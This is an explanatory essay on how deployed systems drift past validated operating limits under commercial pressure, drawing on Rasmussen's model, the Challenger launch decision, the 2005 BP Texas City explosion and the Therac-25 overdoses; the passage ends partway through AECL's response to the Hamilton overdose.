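# Keeping deployed systems within their validated operating limits under commercial pressure

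## Operating limits, validation and production pressure

An operating envelope is the range of conditions, such as speed, load, temperature, weather and task, in which a system's designers intend it to run. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a Surfing Complexity blog essay on safety research, describes an aircraft's flight envelope as a region bounded by the stall speed, the top speed and the maximum altitude. Refineries, radiotherapy machines, nuclear reactors, heavy lorries, self-driving cars and large AI models also have envelopes of some kind, but the evidence for their limits and the consequences of reaching them vary greatly.

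Engineers find a system's operating limits by testing and analysis, and a regulator often approves them. Once the system is in service, people come to depend on it for income. Running it a little faster, hotter or longer, or in slightly worse weather, tends to bring in money or avoid a delay, and most of the time nothing goes wrong. Production pressure is the push from demand, revenue, schedule or competition to get more out of a system in this way.

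### Four boundaries

A machine has at least four limits, so an argument about whether somebody broke "the limit" often depends on which one the speaker means.

Suppose a crane's maker hangs 12.5 tonnes from the hook, measures the strain in the jib and finds the jib sound. That figure is the validated limit, the boundary up to which tests or analysis show the system to be safe. An inspector then approves the crane for 10 tonnes, which is the certified limit, the boundary that a regulator or other approving body accepts. The crew are behind schedule and have got used to lifting 11 tonnes, so 11 is the limit in daily practice. The jib would buckle at some load above all these figures. Nobody knows that load exactly, because measuring it would destroy the crane, and it falls as the steel rusts.

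Each lift of 11 tonnes is an exceedance, which is one instance of running the system outside its limit, here the certified one. The margin is the difference between the load the crew lift, 11 tonnes, and the unknown load at which the crane would fail. It matters more than any other quantity here, but nobody can read it off a plate. The crew lifted 10.2 tonnes one afternoon to save a second trip, then 10.5, and probably never decided to ignore the inspector. Drift is this gradual movement of normal practice towards or past a limit, without a single decision to abandon it.

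The four figures may fall in a different order. If an inspector accepts a figure on poor evidence, or on evidence about another part of the machine, the certified limit lies beyond anything that tests support. A crew can then obey every rule and still work beyond what anyone has tested. The validated figure also holds only under its own assumptions, such as level ground, little wind and a jib without cracks. Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) makes this point about chemical and nuclear plants. Once the authorities accept a predicted risk, the operator has to keep the assumptions behind the prediction true.

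An operating limit can be advisory or enforced. An advisory limit states a figure or gives a warning but does not stop the system, such as a maximum load painted on a crane's jib. An enforced limit stops or restricts the system at that point, such as a load sensor that cuts power to the hoist. An advisory limit depends entirely on the person reading it to comply, at the moment when ignoring it would be most useful. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because somebody usually holds a key to the cut-out or has the authority to grant a waiver.

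An automated system's envelope is called its operational design domain (ODD). It consists of the conditions in which the system's makers designed it to function, such as road type, speed, weather and place. A car's ODD might be motorways in one country, by day, in dry weather, below 60 km/h. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium of carmakers, first proposed the term, and industry and government now broadly accept it as a way for manufacturers to express their design intent.

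An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a manufacturer intends a system to operate. The manufacturer can write it before running a single test, so a published ODD is not by itself a validated limit, and in most places it is not a certified one either. It also tends to use categories, such as "light rain", for conditions that vary by degree. In 2021 NIST proposed a more exact companion, the operating envelope specification, a structured description of the driving environment from which an assessor can calculate how a vehicle should perform there. NIST intended it for testing and certification, and also for use on the road, since the vehicle itself needs the information to respond safely. An automated vehicle has to detect that it is leaving its domain. A run-time monitor does this by checking during operation whether the system is inside its envelope, and it triggers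 a fallback if the system is not.

### Why work migrates towards the limit

Rasmussen spent decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, where his group began with control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led the group to look at operators, managers and finally lawmakers. His 1997 paper gives the best-known account of how organisations move from safe to unsafe practices without meaning to.

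Rasmussen pictures all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. If work crosses the boundary of economic failure, it costs more than it earns and the business cannot go on. If it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload, the staff cannot or will not keep up. If it crosses the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, it can end in an accident. Instructions don't settle every detail, so people have a lot of freedom within these boundaries, and they use it to try things out. One person skips a check on a busy day, and another finds a quicker order for the same steps. Rasmussen compares these small variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas.

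Two steady pressures give direction to otherwise random variation in how people work. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure, and workers look for the easiest way to do the job, which moves it away from overload. Together, these pressures push the work towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Rasmussen concludes that the work will "very likely" migrate there, and that an accident may follow if crossing the boundary is irreversible.

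Rasmussen's argument does not assume that anyone acts in bad faith. He observes that people practically never follow rules and instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can strike simply by working to rule. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find someone who violated a formal rule by following established practice. Finding that person does not explain much about the accident, because people were violating the same rule on the days when nothing happened.

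People approaching the safety boundary are less likely to notice it than the limits on spending and workload. Overspending shows up in the accounts, and overwork is plain by the end of a shift. But engineers usually give hazardous systems defence in depth, which means several protections in a row, so that one failure alone cannot cause a disaster. Breaching one of them therefore has no immediate visible effect. A worker who disables an alarm and sees nothing happen has learned only that the other defences held. Where the boundary lies for that worker also depends on what people in other departments have done to their own defences, which the worker cannot see.

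Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment to the vessel, truck companies routinely brought excess loads, passenger managers accepted excess numbers, and operations managers pressed for quick turnarounds at a berth that did not suit the ship. Each made a local saving, but none could see the combined effect. On Rasmussen's account, people see that the limit of safe operation has been crossed only when some ordinary variation in someone's behaviour triggers an accident. Had that person acted differently, something else would very likely have triggered one later.

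The early part of this process is easier to see in a case that did not end in disaster. NOPSEMA's *Risk migration* (2021), an information paper from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, describes a facility whose crew was closing off old wells. The planning studies had rated further sources of gas as "not credible", and the engineers had specified the fluid-handling equipment for minimal residues. Far more gas came up than the equipment was specified to handle. Stopping to reassess would have had a certain and measurable cost in rig time and equipment hire. The crew instead shut the engine-room air intakes, choked back the flow and vented the gas overboard. The method worked, so they used it again on further wells. Nobody was hurt and nothing caught fire. Inspectors found out when they noticed an entry in a daily drilling report.

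NOPSEMA calls the underlying difficulty a feedback imbalance, in which stopping has an immediate, countable cost but losing safety margin may have no observable effect. Each successful departure becomes the norm from which the next one starts. The regulator presents this as a possible explanation of the crew's choices, not a verified finding, and Rasmussen's model as a whole warrants the same caution. He drew much of his support from court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, all cases where the drift ended in catastrophe, and safety researchers still argue over how anyone could test the theory.

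Rasmussen's model also calls for care because it is simplified. Surfing Complexity points out that his space has a single dangerous edge, whereas the safety researcher David Woods thinks in terms of an envelope with several, like an aircraft's. In Woods's version, the pressure to be faster and cheaper also makes a system brittle, so it copes badly when it nears an edge.

Rasmussen expects little from widening the safety margin, because people adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns counteract cost pressure only while someone sustains them. He thinks the most promising remedy is to make the boundary visible and let people learn to cope near it, and he suggests that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping a large margin that erodes unpredictably. This approach is reasonable for a process whose failure point engineers can locate, but much less so when they cannot.

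### The Challenger launch, January 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint between segments with two rubber O-rings.

The temperature of those joints at launch had ranged from 53 to 81°F on the 24 earlier flights, according to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident. The forecast for the next morning was a low of about 22°F, with 26°F at the planned launch time. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would move too slowly to seal the gap as the motor ignited. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a teleconference the evening before the launch, Thiokol's vice president of engineering,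 Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

The 53°F limit was the coldest joint temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and on that flight soot had blown past the primary rings. No authority had certified the limit, and it had hardly been validated. Thiokol had fired a test motor at 40°F without damage, but the motor lay on its side, and the testimony suggests that technicians had smoothed the insulating putty beforehand. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, understood that the motor was qualified for 40 to 90°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, replied that the 40°F referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was then 55°F. McDonald told the Presidential Commission that he thought this interpretation "asinine", because such a large mass of propellant would barely cool in several hours of extreme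 cold.

NASA had no launch temperature limit for the joint, only one for the outside air, which Mulloy gave as 31°F in testimony to the Presidential Commission. The air had warmed to 36°F by the time of the launch, according to the findings as printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), so on Mulloy's reading of the criteria the launch broke no certified limit. The Commission put the vehicle's joint temperature at 31°F, coincidentally the same figure as the air limit, which was 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight.

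Thiokol reversed its advice that same evening. Mulloy objected that the engineers were inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing criteria, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under the new one. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept objecting to the launch. Then Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

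Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night its people were trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. Probably nobody could have. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, remarked to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held, so a proof that all would fail would have been wrong.

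The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how NASA had reached this point in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She expected to find misconduct, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, but concluded that people had largely followed NASA's procedures while their shared sense of acceptable risk shifted. She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal what its own rules first treated as a warning.

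The Presidential Commission's history of the O-rings fits that description closely. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second flight, in 1981, inspectors found a ring with 0.053 inches burned away. By 1984 engineers had calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA therefore accepted erosion as a condition of flight, with a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, where a newer calculation had put the maximum at 0.070. NASA then placed a formal constraint on further launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, so in practice the limit was only advisory.

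The Presidential Commission stressed that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the O-ring history or the engineers' objections, and thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have gone ahead had they known. That suggests the remedy is better reporting. But if Vaughan is right, better reporting would have helped less than one might hope, because many of the people who did have the data had already learned to regard the damage as normal.

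On the night before the launch, the managers also compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, and found no pattern. Including the undamaged flights reveals one. By the Presidential Commission's count, joints between segments had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later fitted a logistic regression, a curve relating the chance of damage to temperature, to the 23 flights whose boosters had been recovered for inspection. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, and at least 2% had NASA waited for 60°F. The 13% estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve, because 31°F is so far below the temperature of the coldest previous flight. But the records available that evening were enough to show, without extrapolation,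 that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

### What a clean record proves

If the true risk was about 13%, a shuttle launched in those conditions would have returned safely about seven times in eight. After a safe return, everyone involved could have cited a successful launch at 31°F.

When disasters are rare, 100 safe exceedances of a limit are only weak evidence that the practice is harmless. Suppose each exceedance carries an independent 1 in 500 chance of disaster. The chance of getting through 100 of them safely is 0.998 to the power 100, or about 82%, so an operator with this record has most likely seen no disasters. Suppose also that a manager started out thinking it equally likely that the practice was harmless and that it carried the 1 in 500 risk. A harmless practice would always produce a clean record, and the dangerous one would produce it 82% of the time, so after 100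 clean runs the manager should be only 55% confident that the practice is harmless (1 divided by 1.82).

A record without disasters also puts an upper bound on the risk per run. If *p* is the chance of disaster per run, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*) to the power 100, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03. A hundred clean runs therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, only risks above about 3% per run. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of runs, so an operator needs about 1,500 clean runs to exclude a risk of 1 in 500. The shuttle's 24 successful flights excluded only risks above about 12% per flight, and strictly only for launches like those already made, none of which had joints below 53°F.

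By pooling records, an industry or its regulator can learn what a single site almost certainly will not. If ten plants have the same habit and each exceeds its limit 100 times, the chance that at least one of them suffers a disaster is about 86%. The calculation also assumes a constant risk. If practice keeps drifting further past the limit, the next run will be riskier than the early successes were, and the calculation will understate the risk.

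A record of disasters avoided is weak evidence that a system is safe. A tally in NASA's copy of the hearings on the Challenger accident lists some erosion in 6 of 171 joints between booster segments, with the primary ring sealing effectively in all those examined. In his appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, Feynman argued that because the design did not allow for erosion, its occurrence was a warning that nobody understood the joint. He compared surviving it to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

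Rasmussen describes how the nuclear industry handles hazards that are too rare and too severe to learn about from accidents. It builds several independent protections and checks each one separately in operation. Three protections that each fail 1 time in 20 will, if independent, all fail together 1 time in 8,000. Confirming that figure directly would take about 24,000 runs without a failure, whereas 60 tests of a single protection have about a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs 1 time in 20. The approach depends on the protections being independent, however, and a single budget cut or tight schedule can weaken all three at once.

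## BP's Texas City refinery, 2005: written limits that start-ups routinely exceeded

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured another 180. Operators were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance and had filled it far above the level in their written procedure. Earlier crews had also exceeded that level, and it is possible to count how often because the control computer had kept data from five years of start-ups. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents for the US government and cannot fine anyone.

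### The tower and its level limit

The raffinate splitter was a column 170 feet (52 m) tall. Raffinate is a mixture of liquid hydrocarbons that ends up in petrol, jet fuel and chemicals. Pumps fed it into the column near the middle, and a furnace heated the liquid at the bottom. The lighter part boiled, rose through 70 trays and left through a pipe at the top. The heavier part left at the bottom and flowed through a valve to storage.

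During normal operation, only the base of the tower held a pool of liquid, and a level transmitter measured its depth over a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. Under the start-up procedure, operators were to fill the tower to 50% of that span, about 6.5 feet, and then set the outlet valve to automatic to hold the level there. One alarm sounded at 7.6 feet, and a second, on a separate switch, should have sounded at 7.9 feet. Once the liquid rose past the top of the span, operators could not readily tell how much the tower held.

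Operators preferred to start with the level above 50% because it swung widely as the tower warmed up. If it fell too far, liquid would stop flowing to the furnace, whose tubes could then overheat. An automatic trip would cut off the furnace's fuel and halt the start-up. Too little liquid therefore caused prompt and obvious problems, but the operators knew of none from too much, and BP had not trained them in the hazards of overfilling a tower.

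The 50% figure was an instruction, and there is little sign that it was based on a validated limit. Federal rules required BP to write down safe operating limits and the consequences of exceeding them, but BP's list for this unit gave no maximum liquid level for the tower. The list gave a maximum pressure of 70 psi, although BP had lowered the actual maximum to 40 psi in 2003.

### The morning of 23 March

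Operators had reported during the shutdown that the level transmitter needed repair, but supervisors postponed the work until after the start-up because the schedule left too little time. On 22 March a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms, again for lack of time, and then initialled the procedure as if they had completed the checks.

The night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 and stayed on for the rest of the incident. The second alarm never sounded because worn parts had jammed its switch. The night operator stopped filling when the transmitter read 99%, left the start-up for the day shift to finish, and went home about an hour early. The logbook entry contained little more than a note that some raffinate had gone into the unit.

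The day operator was working his 29th consecutive 12-hour shift and ran two other units from the same control room. He received garbled instructions about which storage tanks were full and understood that he should not send heavy raffinate to storage. When feed resumed at 9:51 a.m., the outlet valve was shut. About 20,000 barrels a day flowed in and almost nothing flowed out, but a faulty meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving. The inflow and outflow readings were on different screens. At 10:47 the only supervisor on shift with experience of the unit left for a family emergency, and nobody with his experience took over.

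Operators lit the first furnace burners at 9:55. From then on the transmitter showed a level that was slowly falling, as the operator expected during heating. The CSB later worked out the true levels:

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | about 13 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
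| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The transmitter measured the liquid's upward push on a submerged displacer. Once the displacer was completely covered, adding more liquid did not change the push, but heating the liquid reduced it, because hot liquid is less dense. Technicians had also not calibrated the instrument for this liquid's density at its operating temperature. Someone might have checked the level by eye through the tower's sight glass, but it had been too dirty to use for several years.

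The pressure rose at 12:41, and the crew attributed this to overheating, which was common in start-ups. They vented some gas, turned the furnace down and began opening the outlet valve. Liquid started to leave the bottom of the tower at 12:59. On its way out, the hot liquid warmed the incoming feed in a heat exchanger, so the tower's contents expanded further even as their total quantity began to fall.

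At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into the vapour pipe, which ran 148 feet down to three relief valves. The weight of liquid in the pipe raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 to about 64 psi. The valves opened at around 40 psi, as designed, and in six minutes released 51,900 gallons towards the blowdown drum, a vessel that collected such discharges and vented them to the open air through a tall stack. The drum and stack together held 22,800 gallons. The drum's high-level alarm failed, and liquid shot out of the stack, fell and evaporated into a cloud. The cloud exploded at 1:20, probably ignited by an idling pickup truck about 25 feet from the drum.

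All 15 people killed were contractors who were working in or near office trailers and had no part in the start-up. The closest trailer was 121 feet from the drum. Of the injured, 66 needed medical treatment beyond first aid or could not do their normal work afterwards.

### Nineteen start-ups

The unit had started up 19 times since April 2000, including the last start-up. The CSB found that crews had filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of these start-ups and had kept the level there for more than an hour in eight. The pressure exceeded its alarm setting in 14. Both level and pressure stayed within bounds in only one start-up.

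Operators tended to let the level run high rather than low. Across the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm went off 65 times and was active for more than 50 hours, while the low-level alarm went off nine times and was active for about five hours. When an alarm is on for much of every start-up, people can no longer use it to recognise an unusual one, which is close to what Vaughan meant by the normalisation of deviance.

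Managers did not treat any of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal or investigate them, although the pressure in two had probably been high enough to open the relief valves. The stack had also been involved in eight serious incidents from 1994 to 2004, and in six of them flammable vapour formed a cloud at or near ground level. The CSB says in its summary that Amoco, the refinery's owner until 1999, and BP investigated none of the eight, but says in a later chapter that they investigated three.

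BP had a computer programme, called "operating envelope", that was supposed to record how often and for how long each unit ran outside its limits, and to alert managers. Refinery managers described it to their superiors as an important control on risk. But nobody had ever switched on its reporting function. The programme also had no upper limit for the liquid level in the tower, so it would not have reported a high level even with reporting on.

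Crews had often overfilled the tower during earlier start-ups, but on 23 March the outlet stayed shut for about three hours while feed flowed in. The habit of running high did not by itself cause the overflow, but it made a reading of 97% look ordinary to the operator who resumed the filling, and it made the first alarm useless as a warning. The 18 start-ups without an explosion did not offer much reassurance either, because by the rule of thumb for clean runs they rule out only a risk above about one in six per start-up.

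### Why nothing stopped the filling

The level limit was only advisory, because the tower had no interlock to close the feed or shut down the furnace when the liquid rose too high. Such an interlock would have needed its own working sensor, since an interlock wired to the faulty transmitter could have failed with it.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive had already recommended automatic protection against overfilling after a 1994 accident at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators there pumped liquid into a tower for several hours while its outlet was shut and their instruments were misleading, and the release exploded. The agency sent its lessons to the industry, including BP.

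Safety reviews at Texas City relied too heavily on instruments. A review of the relief system concluded that overfilling was not a credible event because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. Yet neither was on the refinery's list of critical instruments, and the CSB found no record of any work on the transmitter in the previous five years. Rasmussen warned about this failure, in which people accept a risk based on certain assumptions but nobody makes sure those assumptions still hold.

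In a 2004 strategy document, managers also said that the refinery would rely where possible on staff and procedures instead of new hardware, and acknowledged that staff would have to work within a "shrinking margin for error". The document came too late to explain why the tower had no trip. In discussing the missing trip, the CSB cites no decision to leave it out to save money.

### Budgets, staffing and the blowdown drum

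BP merged with Amoco in 1999, and executives in London called for a 25% cut in fixed costs, which the refinery nearly achieved. Managers combined two control-room posts into one, and later gave the same operator a third unit. BP estimated that running the three units on a normal day took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 recommended a second operator for start-ups, but managers provided one only for certain stages. The training department shrank from 28 people to eight between 1998 and 2004, and its head told investigators that the move to computer-based courses was a business decision to minimise costs.

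BP executives in London knew the plant was in poor condition. A 2002 study, which the site's director shared with them, found more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and warned of a possible major accident. BP still set a target of cutting the budget by another 25% for 2005.

The blowdown drum has the longest paper trail. Amoco's safety standard, which BP kept, called for replacing such drums with safer systems, such as a flare that burns the vapour, whenever a unit underwent a major modification. Several chances to do so passed:

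- In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, cited a similar system elsewhere in the refinery as unsafe. Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it in a settlement.
- In 1993 Amoco declined to fund a $400 million project that would have eliminated the stacks.
- In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment, still without a flare.
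- In 2002 engineers offered to size a new flare line so that it could also serve this unit. A smaller line saved $150,000, and the refinery's management chose to "bank the savings".

### What injury rates measure

Managers could make these decisions and still believe that safety was improving, because they measured it mainly by personal injuries. OSHA's recordable injury rate is the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year, excluding deaths. Most of these come from everyday hazards such as falls. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases, which requires work such as repairing a jammed level switch. A refinery can therefore lower its injury rate, for example by teaching people to hold the handrail, while its process safety gets worse.

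Because explosions are rare, useful indicators of process safety count weakened defences, such as overdue inspections, untested relief valves, releases that did not ignite and hours spent beyond an operating limit. Texas City's safety engineers tracked some of these, but none affected anyone's bonus. The engineers also planned to track exceedances of safe operating limits but had not yet begun. The 2003–2004 bonus scheme gave cost measures 50% of the weight and safety 10%, with safety measured only by the recordable injury rate. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004. The report to BP's chief executive on that year omitted their deaths and described "real advancements" in safety.

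On the CSB's recommendation, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, chaired by the former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The panel (2007) reached the same view of the injury figures as the CSB, finding that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" better injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, in a passage quoted by the trade journalist Izundu. It also warned that time without an accident can breed complacency: "People can forget to be afraid." BP could have learned the point about injury rates from its own staff. In 2004 three of its engineers, one of them the process safety manager at Texas City, published the lessons of earlier accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland and wrote that counting days away from work gives a poor indication of process safety.

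### How far cost pressure explains the explosion

The CSB concluded that cost-cutting, under-investment and production pressure from BP's executives had impaired process safety at Texas City. The budget targets, merged posts and rejected flare connections are well documented. The conclusion that they led to this explosion is partly an inference, and that inference is stronger for some of them than for others.

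Managers rejected a flare system to save money. A flare system with a large enough collecting drum would have contained the liquid, but engineers who did not think overfilling was credible might well have built the drum too small. In December 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during a start-up. Liquid filled the flare's collecting drum and got into the fuel gas, and flames shot out of two furnaces.

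The effect of staffing is harder to judge, because a second operator might have compared inflow with outflow or might have trusted the same false readings. The CSB says only that fatigue "likely" contributed, based on the day operator's shifts and his own account of sleeping five to six hours a night. The location of the trailers, which determined who died, had the least to do with cost. BP put them near the unit mainly because the spot was convenient for the contractors' work next door.

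The most direct evidence of production pressure is on a much smaller scale. To keep to the schedule, supervisors postponed the transmitter repair and cut short the alarm checks, and the transmitter and the alarm then both failed. Repairing the transmitter on time might not have prevented its failure, because the refinery's data sheets were out of date and a technician might have recalibrated it for the wrong density.

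BP's own investigation put more weight on the people running the unit. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), the company said its staff's failure to follow established procedures led to the overfilling and was a critical factor in the explosion. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) adds that BP named four such factors, each necessary for the accident to happen, and also identified underlying system causes.

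BP correctly said that the tower would not have overflowed if the operator had followed the procedure and put the outlet valve on automatic. That does not explain why he left it shut, or why crews had departed from the procedure in most of the earlier start-ups. Managers at the refinery had certified the procedure every year as complete and up to date, but it had no instructions for stopping a start-up halfway and handing it to another shift, or for coping with the swings in level that crews met almost every time.

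## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, 1985–1987: software checks in place of hardware interlocks

The designers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, moved many of its interlocks from hardware into software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the effects.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 and installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the case in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, using lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could not get detailed information about how AECL had developed and managed the software, which limits what anyone can say about the company's motives.

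### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 was a medical accelerator that could treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Electrons do not travel far into the body, so for deeper tumours the machine fired them into a target to produce X-rays.

In electron mode, the Therac-25 used a low beam current, and scanning magnets spread the narrow beam over the treatment area. X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much current, because a cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed much of their energy. At that current, the patient received an ordinary dose only if the target and filter were in place. Otherwise the electrons went straight into the patient, usually concentrated on a small spot.

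A turntable rotated the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. A third position, called field light, held a mirror for aiming the machine with ordinary light, so no beam was supposed to come on there. Three small switches reported the turntable's position to the computer.

The essential limit was therefore that the machine use high current only with the target in place. AECL had weak evidence that the machine would stay within this limit. Its safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The analysis still gave a probability of 1 in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, and 4 in a billion that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either figure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not examine the design in depth before sale. It required only a notification showing that the machine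 was substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

### What the Therac-20 had in hardware

AECL had developed an earlier machine, the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. They added a minicomputer to an existing CGR accelerator to make it more convenient to use. Hospitals had used that accelerator without a computer, so its safety protections were built into the hardware, and the Therac-20 kept them. Independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks checked that the machine was set up safely.

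AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware interlocks used on earlier machines. The computer moved the turntable, checked its position and determined whether the beam could come on. A single programmer had written the software over several years, adapting code from the older Therac-6, and AECL also reused some routines from the Therac-20.

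### An edit within eight seconds

The first of the two known faults caused both overdoses at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler in 1986. It needed an experienced operator who typed quickly:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, since most patients needed them, and moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. A routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
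3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were over.
4. The routine was supposed to notice the edit and start again. It waited for the magnets by running a delay subroutine several times, and that subroutine looked for edits only while a particular flag was on. The subroutine switched the flag off at the end of its first run, so the later runs missed the edit.
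5. A separate routine read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The first routine finished, found data entry marked as complete and did not run again.

The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons. The program apparently did not compare the two settings. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready".

This is a race condition, an error whose result depends on the order in which parts of a program finish. A tester who typed slowly would never have seen it. AECL's engineers spent a day on the machine after the first Tyler overdose without reproducing the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator retraced her steps. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger the fault at will.

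### A counter that returned to zero

The second fault caused an overdose at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the operator finished setting up the patient, the program ran a test routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a variable, and the program checked the turntable's position unless that variable was zero.

The variable occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned it to zero. On every 256th pass, the program skipped the position check and recorded no fault, even if the turntable was in the wrong position.

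In Yakima the operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to check the aim. According to AECL's reconstruction, he gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back for treatment, just as the counter reached zero. The beam came on at full energy with no target in place and no scanning, and scattered off the mirror into the patient.

AECL repaired the counter by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero number on every pass instead of adding to it. The repair was simple but unrelated to the Tyler fault, and correcting the Tyler fault would not have repaired the counter.

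### Why the Therac-20 only blew fuses

Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, heard about the Tyler accidents and wondered whether his Therac-20 could fail the same way. Whenever a new class of students began training on the machine, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Borger found that certain ways of editing the prescription caused the blown fuses, and he traced them to the same software error found at Tyler.

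On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. It had been blowing fuses ever since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody had connected the blown fuses with the software. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines.

A good safety record for the Therac-20 therefore reflected the software and hardware together, and gave little information about how the software would behave alone. In *The Therac-25*, a reassessment of the case, Leveson (2017) argues more generally that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting, so code that was harmless in one machine may be lethal in another.

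### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment at the time was about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). About 500 rads over the whole body kills half of those exposed. The overdosed Therac-25 patients received far more than that, though over a smaller area.

| Date and place | Prescribed dose (rads) | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | not reported | one or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | lost a breast and the use of an arm |
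| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | not reported | 13,000–17,000 | died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985, Yakima | not reported | no figure; much lower than in 1987 | survived with scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986, Tyler | 180 | 16,500–25,000 | paralysed; died of complications after five months |
| April 1986, Tyler | not reported | up to about 25,000 | died after three weeks |
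| January 1987, Yakima | 86 | 8,000–10,000 | died in April; already had terminal cancer |

The dose figures are rough. The April 1986 estimate is what AECL measured when it reproduced the fault, whereas Hager had established only that the dose was above 4,000 rads. Clinics that simulated the faults got very different results because the software set different starting pulse rates on different machines.

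Nobody knows which errors caused the first three overdoses. The Hamilton case resembles the later Yakima one, and an FDA official thought the cause was probably the same.

### "Five orders of magnitude"

The physicist at Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could operate in electron mode without scanning the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him this was impossible. The patient sued in November 1985, but AECL did not investigate her case at that time.

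AECL investigated the Hamilton overdose but could not reproduce the fault. It suspected one of the turntable's position switches and redesigned how the computer read them. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But it acknowledged in its report to the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

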